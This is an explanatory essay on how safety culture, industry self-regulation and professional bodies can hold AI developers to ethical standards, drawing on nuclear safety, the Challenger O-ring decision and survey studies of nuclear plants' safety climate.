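# Safety culture and professional oversight as means of keeping AI development ethical

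## Who can hold AI developers to ethical standards

Ethical oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) development means setting standards for the people and companies who build AI systems, checking whether they meet those standards, and acting when they do not. Governments do some of this through regulation. The rest falls to the companies themselves, to industry bodies that they set up together, and to the professional organisations that engineers and auditors join. Nuclear power, aviation and accounting have decades of experience with such arrangements, some of it bad. The AI industry has far less, and most of its oversight arrangements are new and voluntary.

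### Many principles, few ways to enforce them

Many written ethical standards for AI already exist. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, cited at least 84 initiatives that had published ethical principles for AI, and noted that many had converged on principles close to those of medical ethics, such as preventing harm and respecting people's autonomy. For *In the realm of paper tigers* (2020), Haas and Gießler reviewed more than 160 AI ethics guidelines collected by AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Berlin, and found that ten had practical enforcement mechanisms. The group no longer maintains the collection, the *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* (2020), which lists 173 guidelines.

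*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites two later counts, a 2023 review of more than 600 "soft law" programmes for AI (standards, certification schemes and statements of principle that no authority can enforce) and a 2024 dataset of more than 1,400 AI standards. These counts cover different kinds of document, so they can't be combined to measure growth. The figure of ten in 160 is more than six years old and may have improved. But *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a comparative case study of companies under competitive pressure, repeats the complaint that many ethical frameworks lack enforcement, accountability and a place in the development process.

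Haas and Gießler give the example of the IEEE, the world's largest professional association of engineers, which had published ethical guidelines. Many engineers at Facebook, Google and Twitter were members, but the three companies did not implement the guidelines, because an engineer's membership places no obligation on the employer. A standard binds only people whom someone has the power to hold to it, so it matters a great deal who has that power.

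### Three supervisors besides the state

The company that employs AI developers supervises them most closely. Its managers decide when a model is ready, and its staff are the first to notice problems. Written procedures matter, but so does safety culture, meaning the shared beliefs, priorities and habits that determine how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with other goals. The concept comes from industries where accidents can be fatal.

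A second possibility is industry self-regulation, in which companies set their own rules and enforce them, or fail to, through a common body that they set up. The member companies usually compete with one another.

Another source of oversight is the professional body, an organisation of individual practitioners that sets standards of competence and conduct. The main examples in computing are the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the IEEE and Britain's BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT. Their members are individuals, not companies, so they keep their obligations when they change jobs.

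The roles of the company, the industry and the profession overlap in places. For instance, an outside auditor receives a fee from the company it examines, may follow an industry body's method, and may belong to a profession with its own rules. It still helps to distinguish the three because each has power over different parties.

### Shneiderman's proposal

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argued in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (draft, February 2020) that designers could achieve high levels of both automation and human control. He wrote that this required good design, sound technical practices, managers who cultivate a culture of safety, and independent oversight. His model for the technical practices was civil aviation, where flight data recorders let investigators reconstruct what went wrong. He gave only a short list of independent overseers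 and conceded that they "need much deeper discussions".

By October he had a fuller scheme. Shneiderman (2020), in *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI*, set out fifteen recommendations, five at each of three levels:

- Software teams should build reliable systems, with audit trails, proper workflows, testing for errors and for bias, and interfaces that explain themselves.
- Organisations should build a safety culture. That means leaders committed to safety, hiring and training to match, extensive reporting of failures and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not), internal review boards, and alignment with industry standards.
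- The industry should have "trustworthy certification by independent oversight". Shneiderman's overseers were government regulators, accounting firms acting as external auditors, insurers who compensate for failures, civil society groups, and professional organisations and research institutes.

The scheme aimed to move from widely discussed ethical principles to practical steps, according to the abstract in the University of Maryland's *HCIL Brown Bag Lunch Seminar*. It holds up well as an early overview. Its first two levels are inside the company and are more specific than the third, which groups together powers that have little in common except that they come from outside the company. A regulator can compel compliance, an insurer can refuse cover, a campaign group can embarrass a company, and a professional body can expel a member. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026),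 a recent review, presents government regulation as a separate fourth level, which helps. Neither version gives the profession its own level, although its members staff the software teams at the lowest level.

VentureBeat's *As AI booms, reducing risks of algorithmic systems is a must* describes a brief from the ACM, a professional body for computing, that called on organisations to develop a "safety culture that embraces human factors engineering". This means paying attention to how systems work in practice when people operate them. Shneiderman told the reporter that he wanted to avoid "the Chernobyl of AI".

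### Four questions

A definition of accountability from public administration can be used to compare a company's review board with a professional conduct committee. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on large language models, adapts this into five elements (actor, forum, standards, process and implications) and holds that the relationship exists only when all five are present. This strict definition is useful because it does not count a company as even partly accountable if breaking its code has no consequences, however good the code is.

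Four questions cover the same ground in plainer words. Who sets the standard? Who detects departures from it? Who judges them? And what follows?

Detection is a separate question here because the theory tends to assume it. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, writes that a forum must be able to request information about the actor's actions, discuss it with the actor, and impose sanctions. But a forum has to know what to request. When a company trains and tests a model on its own computers, outsiders can't see almost everything worth asking about, so even a forum with excellent judges and heavy penalties may never receive a case.

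### A test on the wrong version

A hypothetical case shows how the answers differ. An AI company plans to release a new model on Friday. On Wednesday an engineer happens to notice that her team mistakenly ran one of the safety tests on a three-week-old version of the model, which the company has since trained further. The test checks whether the model will help a user make a biological weapon. The old version passed and the new one probably would too, but nobody knows, and rerunning the test takes four days.

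Within the company, the standard is its own release policy, which we can suppose clearly requires tests on the version that customers will get. The problem was found by luck, but an automatic record of which version each test used would have revealed it anyway. Whoever can move the release date judges the case, and that may well be an executive whose bonus depends on keeping the date. The company could then delay the release, go ahead with a written exception, or go ahead with nothing in writing. The engineer could be thanked or get a reputation for being difficult. Safety culture matters here because whether she speaks up at all probably depends on what she has seen happen to colleagues who did.

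If the company belongs to an industry body that requires members to test what they ship, it can no longer quietly rewrite the standard on its own. But the body has no inspector on site, so it will learn of the mistake only if the company reports it or somebody later reads the test records. The judges would come from rival companies. They would understand those records better than almost anyone, and they would also know that their own firms might be judged next. The penalty might be private criticism, a published finding or, at worst, expulsion, which hurts to the extent that customers, insurers or governments care about membership.

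A professional body could hold its members to ethical standards, but not the companies that employ them. Its code of ethics sets out members' duties. If someone filed a complaint, a panel of fellow practitioners would judge it. Mittelstadt points out that the ACM and the IEEE have no formal sanction beyond expulsion, and that most countries require no licence for software engineering. An expelled member can therefore often keep the same job.

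Only people inside the company can stop Friday's release. The industry body and the profession act weeks or months later, if at all, so any influence they have on Wednesday comes from what the people in the room expect them to do later. If the rerun goes ahead and the model passes, no harm has occurred and outsiders will most likely never hear of the episode, but the testing process is just as flawed as if the model had failed.

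### Licensing, registration and certification

A profession's power to discipline members who break its rules depends on the legal arrangement behind it. The terms for these arrangements are confusing and need explaining.

Licensing is the strictest arrangement. Under the Vermont Statutes (2020), a licence gives a qualified person the right to perform certain tasks and to use the professional title, and anyone who practises without one breaks the law. Certification under the same statutes gives only the right to use the title, so an uncertified person may do the same work but may not claim to be certified.

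Registration means different things in the United States and Britain. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) explains that in the United States, people register by giving the state their name, address and type of service before they start work. The state asks for no proof of training. In Britain, according to the Engineering Council's *Recognition in the UK*, engineers register by joining a professional institution and demonstrating that they meet its standards of competence and commitment. They may then use a protected title such as Chartered Engineer. Registration is voluntary, and anyone may practise engineering without it unless the law restricts the work. British professional registration is therefore close to what Americans call certification, a public list of practitioners who meet a body's standards.

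| Arrangement | Proof of competence needed? | May others do the work? | May others use the title? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Yes | No | No |
| Certification (US) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Registration (US) | No | No, they must sign up first | Yes |
| Professional registration (UK) | Yes | Yes, apart from reserved work | No |

Job titles are a poor guide to whether a credential is a licence or a certification. The NGA gives the example of the "certified nurse aide", who generally needs the certificate to work in a nursing facility and so in effect holds a licence. The "certification" in Shneiderman's third level applies mostly to companies and products, so a company could hold a certificate for its model without employing any certified engineers.

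In the release case, an engineer who lost a professional certificate would lose only a line on her CV. But if the law required a licensed engineer to approve safety tests, she could refuse to approve this one, and her employer could not lawfully give the job to someone without a licence. Licensing may not suit AI work, however. Nebraska's criteria, which the NGA quotes, favour licensing where the potential harm to the public is sufficient, practitioners work independently and are hard to supervise, the law can define the scope of the work, and people don't generally regard the tasks as open to all. The most capable AI models plausibly meet the first condition, but the second and third look doubtful for developers who come from many disciplines and work in large teams under an employer's direction.

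### Where the state comes in

All three supervisors operate close to government. *Self-Regulation* (Ogus, 1997), a survey of research in law and economics, classifies self-regulatory schemes by how independent the rule-makers are of government and how much legal force the rules carry. The schemes range from private rules that a group of firms writes and its members may ignore to rules that a minister approves and that carry legal sanctions for breaches.

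The state mostly acts as a backstop for supervision inside a company. Ogus reports that workplace safety arrangements between employers and employees were effective when they could refer to national standards and both sides knew someone would enforce the result. Workers in small or non-unionised firms had less protection.

Industry bodies have a more awkward relationship with government because companies often offer self-regulation as a replacement for law. Mittelstadt observes that AI companies' public commitments to ethical principles give policymakers a reason not to pursue new regulation. Yet in the studies of advertising that Ogus reviews, self-regulators enforced their rules aggressively only once they saw a threat of public intervention, and researchers observed the same at commodity exchanges. If the same is true of AI, an industry body that persuades legislators not to regulate also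 removes its own main reason to enforce its rules strictly.

Professions depend on the state for their strongest sanction, because only the law can stop an expelled member from earning a living in the field. British law already does this for some jobs. The Engineering Council lists reservoir design, gas fitting and work on higher-risk buildings among the jobs reserved for licensed or otherwise approved people. Governments also need the professions, because practitioners know their field and can write and update its rules more cheaply than officials can. But practitioners may use this power to benefit themselves. Ogus cites strong evidence that lawyers, dentists and even dry cleaners earned more under such regimes than their training and responsibilities could explain.

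The British government is trying to help establish a profession in AI assurance, for the people who check AI systems rather than those who build them. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) judged that it might be too early to set up a regulated industry body, and proposed a consortium to do the preparatory work. The consortium launched in June 2026, chaired by BCS. Its first-year tasks, listed in techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), are a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information that assurance providers need from their clients. A certification scheme may come later, probably starting with auditors. For now, according to techUK, a trade association for technology companies, the field has "no professional body to set and uphold standards".

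## How safety culture works inside a company, and how it fails

The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. In April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a safety test. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported on the accident later that year. *Safety Culture* (2002), J.N. Sorensen's survey for advisers to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, identifies this report as the source of the term. INSAG traced the root cause to the "human element" and called for a "nuclear safety culture" at every operating plant. The idea was older. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, American investigators concluded that the main weaknesses in reactor safety lay in management rather than hardware.

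INSAG did not define safety culture until 1991. It defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that give a nuclear plant's safety issues the attention they deserve as an overriding priority. Sorensen found earlier versions of the concept hard to tell apart from good practice in general, and wrote that readers could easily dismiss it as "another one of those things that seem like a good idea".

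The American industry's version is more detailed. INPO's *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (2012) comes from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which US utilities set up after Three Mile Island. It defines nuclear safety culture as the core values and behaviours that follow when leaders and individuals commit together "to emphasize safety over competing goals". It lists ten traits in three groups:

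- Individuals show personal accountability, a questioning attitude and good safety communication.
- Managers show accountability as leaders, make careful decisions and maintain a respectful work environment.
- The organisation's systems support continuous learning, finding and fixing problems, raising concerns without fear, and controlled work processes.

INPO's definition covers only good safety cultures. A company that usually puts deadlines ahead of safety also has shared habits about safety, and these need explaining too. INPO doesn't prescribe a programme for producing the traits, but some of its detailed attributes are specific enough to use as rules.

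### Five working parts

Safety culture starts with what leaders do when safety conflicts with other goals, such as when a test fails in the week of a launch. Staff learn from the decision what will happen next time. INPO wants leaders to align rewards and sanctions with safety for this reason. It also describes safety, production and cost control as "quite complementary", which may be true over the life of a plant but can be false on a particular night. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the Chernobyl test began many hours late because nearby factories needed power to meet end-of-quarter quotas. The late shift then failed to recognise the hazardous state of the reactor. Leaders can undermine a safety culture by putting the schedule first a few times, even if they never say that safety matters less.

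In a questioning culture, staff ask about anomalies and untested assumptions, and somebody has to answer. INPO expects staff to stop when conditions are uncertain and to offer opposing views. Some teams encourage this with a "premortem", in which they imagine that the project has already failed and list the reasons, so that people can voice doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves. Questions do no good if the organisation adjusts the evidence instead of the plan. Kroll and colleagues report that Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test that revealed the bank's vulnerability to rising interest rates, and responded by changing core assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, bond losses tied to rising rates set off the run that destroyed the bank. Appointing a devil's advocate may not help much either. In experiments on groups, the role had limited effect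 when the dissent was not authentic or the others took it for a procedural exercise.

Authority to stop work lets employees halt an operation when they doubt that it is safe. INPO's rules allow nuclear plant operators to put the plant into a safe condition when they meet something unexpected. Staff must show that an action is safe before they go ahead, but they can stop it without showing that it is unsafe. This authority often exists only on paper. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem". The board concluded that NASA's view of its safety culture "did not reflect reality".

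A company also needs an independent safety team that isn't responsible for the project's deadline. The team reviews test results and anomaly reports and reaches a judgement that the project's managers can't suppress. This fails when the safety staff answer to the people they check, or when there are too few of them. The Presidential Commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 found both problems at NASA. At the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the shuttle's booster rockets, the head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director who oversaw development of the hardware. At headquarters, the chief engineer had a staff of 20, one of whom spent a quarter of their time on shuttle reliability and quality assurance, and another a tenth.

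NASA responded by creating a safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's Administrator. The new reporting line evidently did not ensure good judgement. In 2003 the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) found that the shuttle programme's safety staff had frequently accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, even when they had the tools to do better.

Finally, an organisation has to learn from small failures. Staff report minor faults and near misses, and someone combines the reports to spot trends early enough to fix them. INPO asks for a low threshold for reporting and regular analysis of the reports as a whole. The process can fail because people are afraid to report, a problem that reporting systems and just culture (not punishing honest mistakes that people report) try to solve. It can also fail because nobody combines the reports. In 1983 NASA stopped requiring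 its project offices to report problem trends to shuttle programme managers. Marshall's head of quality assurance, Wiley Bunn, later told the Presidential Commission that anyone who had assembled the booster figures would have seen data that "just jumps off the page at you".

### Four years of damaged seals

Each shuttle booster was a stack of steel segments full of solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each "field joint" between segments, and putty was meant to keep hot gas away from them. The nozzle joint had a similar pair. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings. The Presidential Commission reconstructed what happened when gas did reach them.

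| When | What engineers found | How NASA and Thiokol responded |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Under pressure, the joint opened slightly instead of tightening | A Marshall engineer called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable"; Thiokol expected no significant problem and kept the design |
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring on the second flight | They left it out of the top-level review for the next flight |
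| December 1982 | The backup ring in a field joint could not be relied on | NASA headquarters waived its rule requiring a backup |
| February 1984 | Gas had eroded rings in two joints | Thiokol calculated a maximum erosion of 0.090 inches and showed that a ring missing 0.095 inches still sealed; NASA accepted some erosion |
| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, with the rings at 53°F, soot got past primary rings in both boosters | Thiokol judged the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
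| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and gas eroded the backup | Marshall imposed a formal launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |

This is normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a departure from a safety norm because nothing has yet gone wrong. The norm began as "no hot gas on the rings" and became "no more erosion than a damaged ring can survive", with a margin of about five per cent between the worst predicted damage and the damage that the laboratory ring had withstood. Each flight that returned safely made the new norm look better supported. The new norm also reduced the information going up the hierarchy, because Marshall treated erosion within past experience as normal and stopped logging it as an anomaly. After the cold launch of January 1985, an 18-page analysis that mentioned temperature had shrunk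 to a single chart that omitted it by the time it reached the most senior review.

The launch constraint of 1985 should have interrupted this. But one person, Marshall's booster manager Lawrence Mulloy, imposed the constraint, decided whether each flight satisfied it and signed the waivers. The programme's senior managers apparently did not know the constraint existed.

### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

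NASA planned to launch Challenger on the morning of 28 January, when the temperature was forecast to be about 26°F. The forecast alarmed Thiokol's engineers in Utah. In flight, an O-ring had well under a second to seal. In bench tests the previous year, a squeezed O-ring had stayed in contact with the metal as the gap widened at 100°F, but at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had still not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes.

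At 8:45 that evening, Eastern time, Thiokol presented its case by telephone to NASA managers at Marshall and at the launch site in Florida. The Presidential Commission reconstructed the call from testimony. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any previous flight. Roger Boisjoly, one of the company's seal specialists, couldn't quantify his concern when asked to. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past the seals on a flight at 75°F.

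That was a fair objection to the evidence as Thiokol presented it. The managers compared the temperatures of only the flights that had damage, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern, and left out the flights without damage. Three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had damaged rings in the field joints, compared with all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had made this comparison.

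George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that the company was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. Thiokol asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted about thirty minutes. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued again for a delay. Jerry Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers made the decision without the engineers, and at about 11 p.m. the company recommended launching. The next morning, the seals in a joint of the right booster failed, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

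Boisjoly testified that the meeting had reversed the usual burden of proof. Normally Thiokol had to show that its boosters were ready to fly. That night, he said, "it was up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that they were not. Lund agreed, and said he had not noticed the switch until days later. The reversal was decisive because the evidence was too thin for either side to prove its case. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that he could not have proved that cold seals would fail, since earlier ones had held. Under the rule that INPO later wrote for nuclear plants, the launch would have been postponed.

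The disagreement also stopped at Mulloy's level. Shortly before midnight he spoke to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme, about rough seas in the booster recovery area. He did not mention the O-rings, because he considered that question settled. Aldrich, the launch director and two other senior officials testified that they had not known about Thiokol's objections.

### Did the managers gamble?

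This record can be read as showing that managers knowingly risked seven lives to keep a schedule. The Presidential Commission found that Thiokol's management had reversed itself "to accommodate a major customer", and Feynman called the reasoning behind the earlier flights "a kind of Russian roulette". *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, summarises the Commission as concluding that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. That conclusion covers two very different faults, knowing about a danger and failing to see it.

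In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's managers failed to see the danger. They mostly followed NASA's procedures, rather than breaking rules in a calculated way, and in doing so came to treat each new piece of damage as acceptable. Vaughan named this process normalisation of deviance. Kroll and colleagues summarise the cause as social, organisational, political and economic conditions that obscured the warnings.

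Much of the testimony fits this explanation. Thiokol's engineers shared the belief, at least for a while, that the joints were safe enough. Boisjoly described test results that had been his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal temperatures. Allan McDonald, the Thiokol manager in Florida who argued against the launch until late that night, had written to NASA only seven weeks earlier asking it to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system. Brian Russell, who had prepared that request, told the Commission that he did it "because I was asked to do it". McDonald and Russell seem to have treated the problem as overdue paperwork, which people don't usually do when they think lives are at risk.

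Vaughan's account explains the drift up to early 1985 very well, but the last six months before the launch are harder to explain this way. In July 1985 Boisjoly sent a memo to Lund, one of the four managers who later approved the launch, warning that a failed field joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". By December another engineer, Robert Ebeling, was telling colleagues that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals.

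The accounts call for different remedies. If reckless managers caused the accident, NASA could replace them, but if the procedures allowed honest people to drift into accepting more risk, their replacements would do the same. CAIB's findings seventeen years later, when largely different people were in charge of the programme, support Vaughan's account.

### Are some accidents inevitable?

A more pessimistic theory holds that even an excellent culture can't prevent every disaster. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot observe. In a tightly coupled system, each step quickly sets off the next, leaving no time to stop and think. Small faults that are harmless alone can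 then combine faster than anyone can understand them. Engineers who multiply the low failure rates of individual parts get a reassuringly low estimate of risk that leaves out these interactions.

Safety measures can themselves add interactions, as a leak test on the shuttle did. Before each flight, technicians pumped air into the joints to check that the rings sealed. They raised the pressure over the years because putty could hide a leak at low pressure. But the higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, and the holes directed jets of hot gas onto the rings. As the test pressure in the nozzle joints rose from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 per cent.

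Researchers on "high-reliability organisations" replied to Perrow by studying places such as aircraft carriers, where crews run dangerous technology with few serious accidents. Kroll and colleagues list the habits these organisations tend to share. The organisations treat small irregularities as information, reward maintenance as well as novelty, and have people check one another's work. They spread responsibility for safety widely but make clear who decides. They also rehearse failures so that people practise recognising trouble before it spreads.

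Cases cannot easily settle the dispute. Perrow gave no date by which an accident must happen, so a long safe record does not refute him. His opponents chose organisations with good records, so they cannot say how many others had the same habits and suffered disasters anyway. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies system safety, partly disagrees with both sides. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) quotes her principle that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". A system can hurt people even when every component works as specified, and a system with unreliable components can be safe if it is designed to fail harmlessly. On this view, engineers should design hazards out so that safety depends less on staff being alert.

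Challenger gives Perrow little support. The evening before the launch, the engineers had named the part, how it would fail and the weather that would make it fail. Kroll and colleagues think this is typical, and that people knew about the hazards before most of the famous disasters but did not act. If so, safety culture has plenty to do even if Perrow is right about the remaining accidents.

### Can a company install a safety culture?

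Kroll and colleagues are just as sceptical of companies that treat culture as the solution. They warn that engineers tend to think of culture as something like an operating system that an organisation can install. In their view, culture determines which safety actions staff see as possible and legitimate, but it does not carry them out. A good culture allows a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but whether the junior pilot's decision stands depends on whether the organisation has agreed beforehand that avoiding a catastrophe justifies a short-term loss. Otherwise, people must argue the point afresh each time.

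Kroll and colleagues take their positive example from the software industry. Engineers who keep large online services running use an "error budget", an agreed amount of failure. A team that promises 99.9 per cent availability over thirty days allows itself about 43 minutes of outage. Once it has used those minutes, it delays new features. Executives can usually override the rule, but doing so is deliberately burdensome and requires a written review afterwards. Kroll and colleagues attribute the method's success to leaders committing to it before they know which launch it will delay.

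Challenger largely supports this argument. On the night of the teleconference, the engineers spoke freely for about two hours, and Hardy testified that nobody was in any way restrained from expressing a view. But NASA had not adopted a temperature limit for the joints in advance. The launch director testified that he would have expected such a limit in the launch criteria, and that with that information he would not have launched below 53°F. If a limit had already been in force, the participants would only have had to check the temperature instead of arguing about weak data.

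However, the launch constraint was also a commitment made in advance, and Mulloy waived it six times. Such a rule works only if the person who wants to proceed can't waive it alone and people higher up hear about every exception. The AI company whose engineer found that a safety test had been run on the wrong version of the model would need a written rule that an invalid test blocks the release, and that any waiver needs approval from someone who isn't responsible for the release date. A company can put both requirements in place within days, but it can't make the engineer confident that using the rule won't harm her career just by writing it down.

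Kroll and colleagues perhaps separate culture from procedure too sharply, since seeing a procedure work changes what people believe. They accept that some team training improves safety substantially when it helps people get past hierarchy and rigid roles. Their more serious point is about incentives. Error budgets succeed partly because an outage loses the company money and damages its reputation, so its leaders have their own reasons to keep the commitment. When safety conflicts with both the short-term and long-term interests of a company, they argue, the commitment has to come from outside, through regulation or other pressure. An AI company will notice at once if its service goes down, but if its model helps a stranger build a weapon, most of the harm will fall on people who are neither its customers nor its staff, so its own commitments are likely to be weakest there.

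## Whether safety culture can be measured and whether it prevents accidents

Outsiders who want to press an AI company to improve its safety culture need a way to tell a good culture from a bad one. Nuclear plants, chemical manufacturers and hospitals have the same problem and mostly rely on questionnaires. Strictly speaking, a questionnaire measures safety climate, which is what employees say about safety culture at one point in time, though researchers often use the two terms interchangeably. The scores help an overseer only if workplaces with better scores have fewer accidents. A company deciding whether to spend money on its culture also needs evidence that improving the culture prevents accidents, which is much harder to get.

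### How an assessment works

A thorough assessment of safety culture combines a staff survey with interviews, observation and a review of documents. In *Safety Culture as an Ongoing Process*, John Carroll, a management researcher at MIT, describes a survey and interviews he helped run at an American nuclear plant in 1996. A vice president had noticed that some engineers would not speak up at department meetings. Carroll and his colleagues sent all 130 people in the engineering department an anonymous questionnaire with 45 agree-or-disagree statements and two open questions, and 115 people returned it.

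The answers were hard to interpret. For instance, 85 per cent thought too many of their colleagues worried about getting the blame for mistakes, which could mean that managers blamed people unfairly, that staff worried too much, or that people at the plant made too many mistakes. So the team asked staff, in groups of four to ten, what the answers meant, and put supervisors in separate groups from the people they supervised. The team took notes only on a flip chart that everyone could see. They learned, among other things, that supervisors had growing responsibilities without the resources to carry them out.

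Assessors can also sit in on planning meetings and shift handovers, and note whether anyone questions the plan and how the person in charge reacts. People tend to behave better when they know someone is watching, so it also helps to read documents that staff wrote for other purposes, such as minutes, fault reports and lists of overdue repairs.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gathers similar evidence in its routine inspections. If an inspector finds a worker doing maintenance without an approved work order, the inspector can label the finding as a sign of a wider weakness in how the plant controls its work. Four findings with the same label within twelve months count as a theme, and the NRC then considers whether the plant is dealing with it properly.

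Statistical research relies mostly on surveys, because interviews and observation rarely produce a number that researchers can compare across sites.

### Sixty-three nuclear sites

Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, tested a safety culture survey across almost the entire US nuclear power industry. Morrow and Barnes worked for the NRC, and Koves worked for INPO, the industry's own safety body, which owned the survey data. In the summer of 2010, the survey's organisers invited 6,333 randomly chosen people to take part and received 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites, covering 97 per cent of the country's operating nuclear plants.

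Respondents rated statements such as "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers used half of the responses to find groups of statements that people tended to answer alike, and the other half to test those groups. They kept 60 of the 110 statements, in nine groups, or "factors": management commitment to safety, willingness to raise concerns, decision-making, supervisors' responsibility for safety, questioning attitude, safety communication, personal responsibility, prioritising safety, and training quality.

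They then compared each site's average score with eleven measures of its performance in the same year and the next. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and zero means no straight-line relationship. The negative figures below mean that sites with higher scores tended to have fewer problems. An asterisk marks a statistically significant correlation, meaning that chance alone would produce one at least that strong less than 5 per cent of the time.

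| Record of performance | Correlation with overall score, 2010 | Correlation with overall score, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Safety complaints to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings with a safety-culture label | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Labelled findings about human performance | −0.28* | −0.12 |
| Labelled findings about identifying and fixing problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
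| Themes that the plant was not resolving well enough | −0.23 | −0.26* |
| Level of extra NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Rate of events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Power production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Industrial accident rate | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that it explains. For unplanned shutdowns in 2010, the correlation was 0.37, so the survey scores explain about 14 per cent of the variance between sites. In 2011 they explain about 7 per cent. Someone who used the 2010 scores to predict each site's shutdown rate would make errors only about 7 per cent smaller than someone who guessed the average every time. The scores can still help an inspector decide where to look first. If both measures followed a bell curve, about 62 per cent of the sites in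 the lower half for culture would be in the worse half for shutdowns, compared with 38 per cent of those in the upper half.

Thirteen of the 22 correlations are statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce about one. Several of the records overlap, so the thirteen results aren't independent, but chance is still a poor explanation for the overall pattern.

The exception is the industrial accident rate, which covers injuries serious enough to keep someone off work or on restricted duties. It had no significant link with the overall score in either year, though the 2011 result was borderline and two of the nine factors were significantly linked to it that year. The questions were largely about nuclear safety, so there may be no reason to expect the answers to predict injuries such as falls and back strains.

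Results for single factors are less reliable. Training quality had a correlation of −0.46 with shutdowns in 2010, but only −0.09 in 2011. The correlation between a questioning attitude and complaints to the NRC was steadier, at −0.41 in 2010 and −0.48 in 2011. Morrow and colleagues suggest that employees take their concerns to the regulator when they lose confidence in the plant's own procedures.

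Personal responsibility was only weakly related to the other measures. Its average score was 6.54 out of 7, since nearly everyone agrees that raising safety concerns is part of their job. At Carroll's plant, 99 per cent of respondents also said that safety and quality were as much their responsibility as anyone's. Questions about respondents' own virtue are evidently not worth including in a safety culture survey.

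The researchers also put all nine factors into one equation and reported that together the factors explained between 23 and 52 per cent of the variance in most of the 2010 records. These figures overstate the relationship, because with 63 sites, nine columns of random numbers would explain about 15 per cent on average. After the standard correction for this, the share of variance explained for shutdowns drops from 24 to 12 per cent in 2010, and from 20 to 6 per cent in 2011. For complaints to the NRC, it is still around 40 per cent in both years.

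### Other industries

According to Morrow and colleagues, three meta-analyses (which average results across studies) published between 2006 and 2010 found correlations of −0.22 to −0.39 between safety climate and accidents or injuries. Safety climate therefore accounted for 5 to 15 per cent of the variance in accidents or injuries. The strongest correlation, from *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009), rests on only six studies. Correlations with safe behaviour, such as following procedures, were stronger, at 0.43 to 0.61, which may be partly because the same employees reported both the climate and their own behaviour.

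Jiang, Lavaysse and Probst (2018), in *Safety climate and safety outcomes*, used more data, from 120 samples and 81,213 people. Safety climate had a correlation of 0.49 with safe behaviour but only −0.14 with accidents and injuries, or about 2 per cent of the variance. They matched individual employees' views with outcomes, and individual views usually predict injuries less well than a site's average view. The low figure therefore doesn't refute the nuclear results, but it is a reason not to rely on one person's questionnaire to predict accidents.

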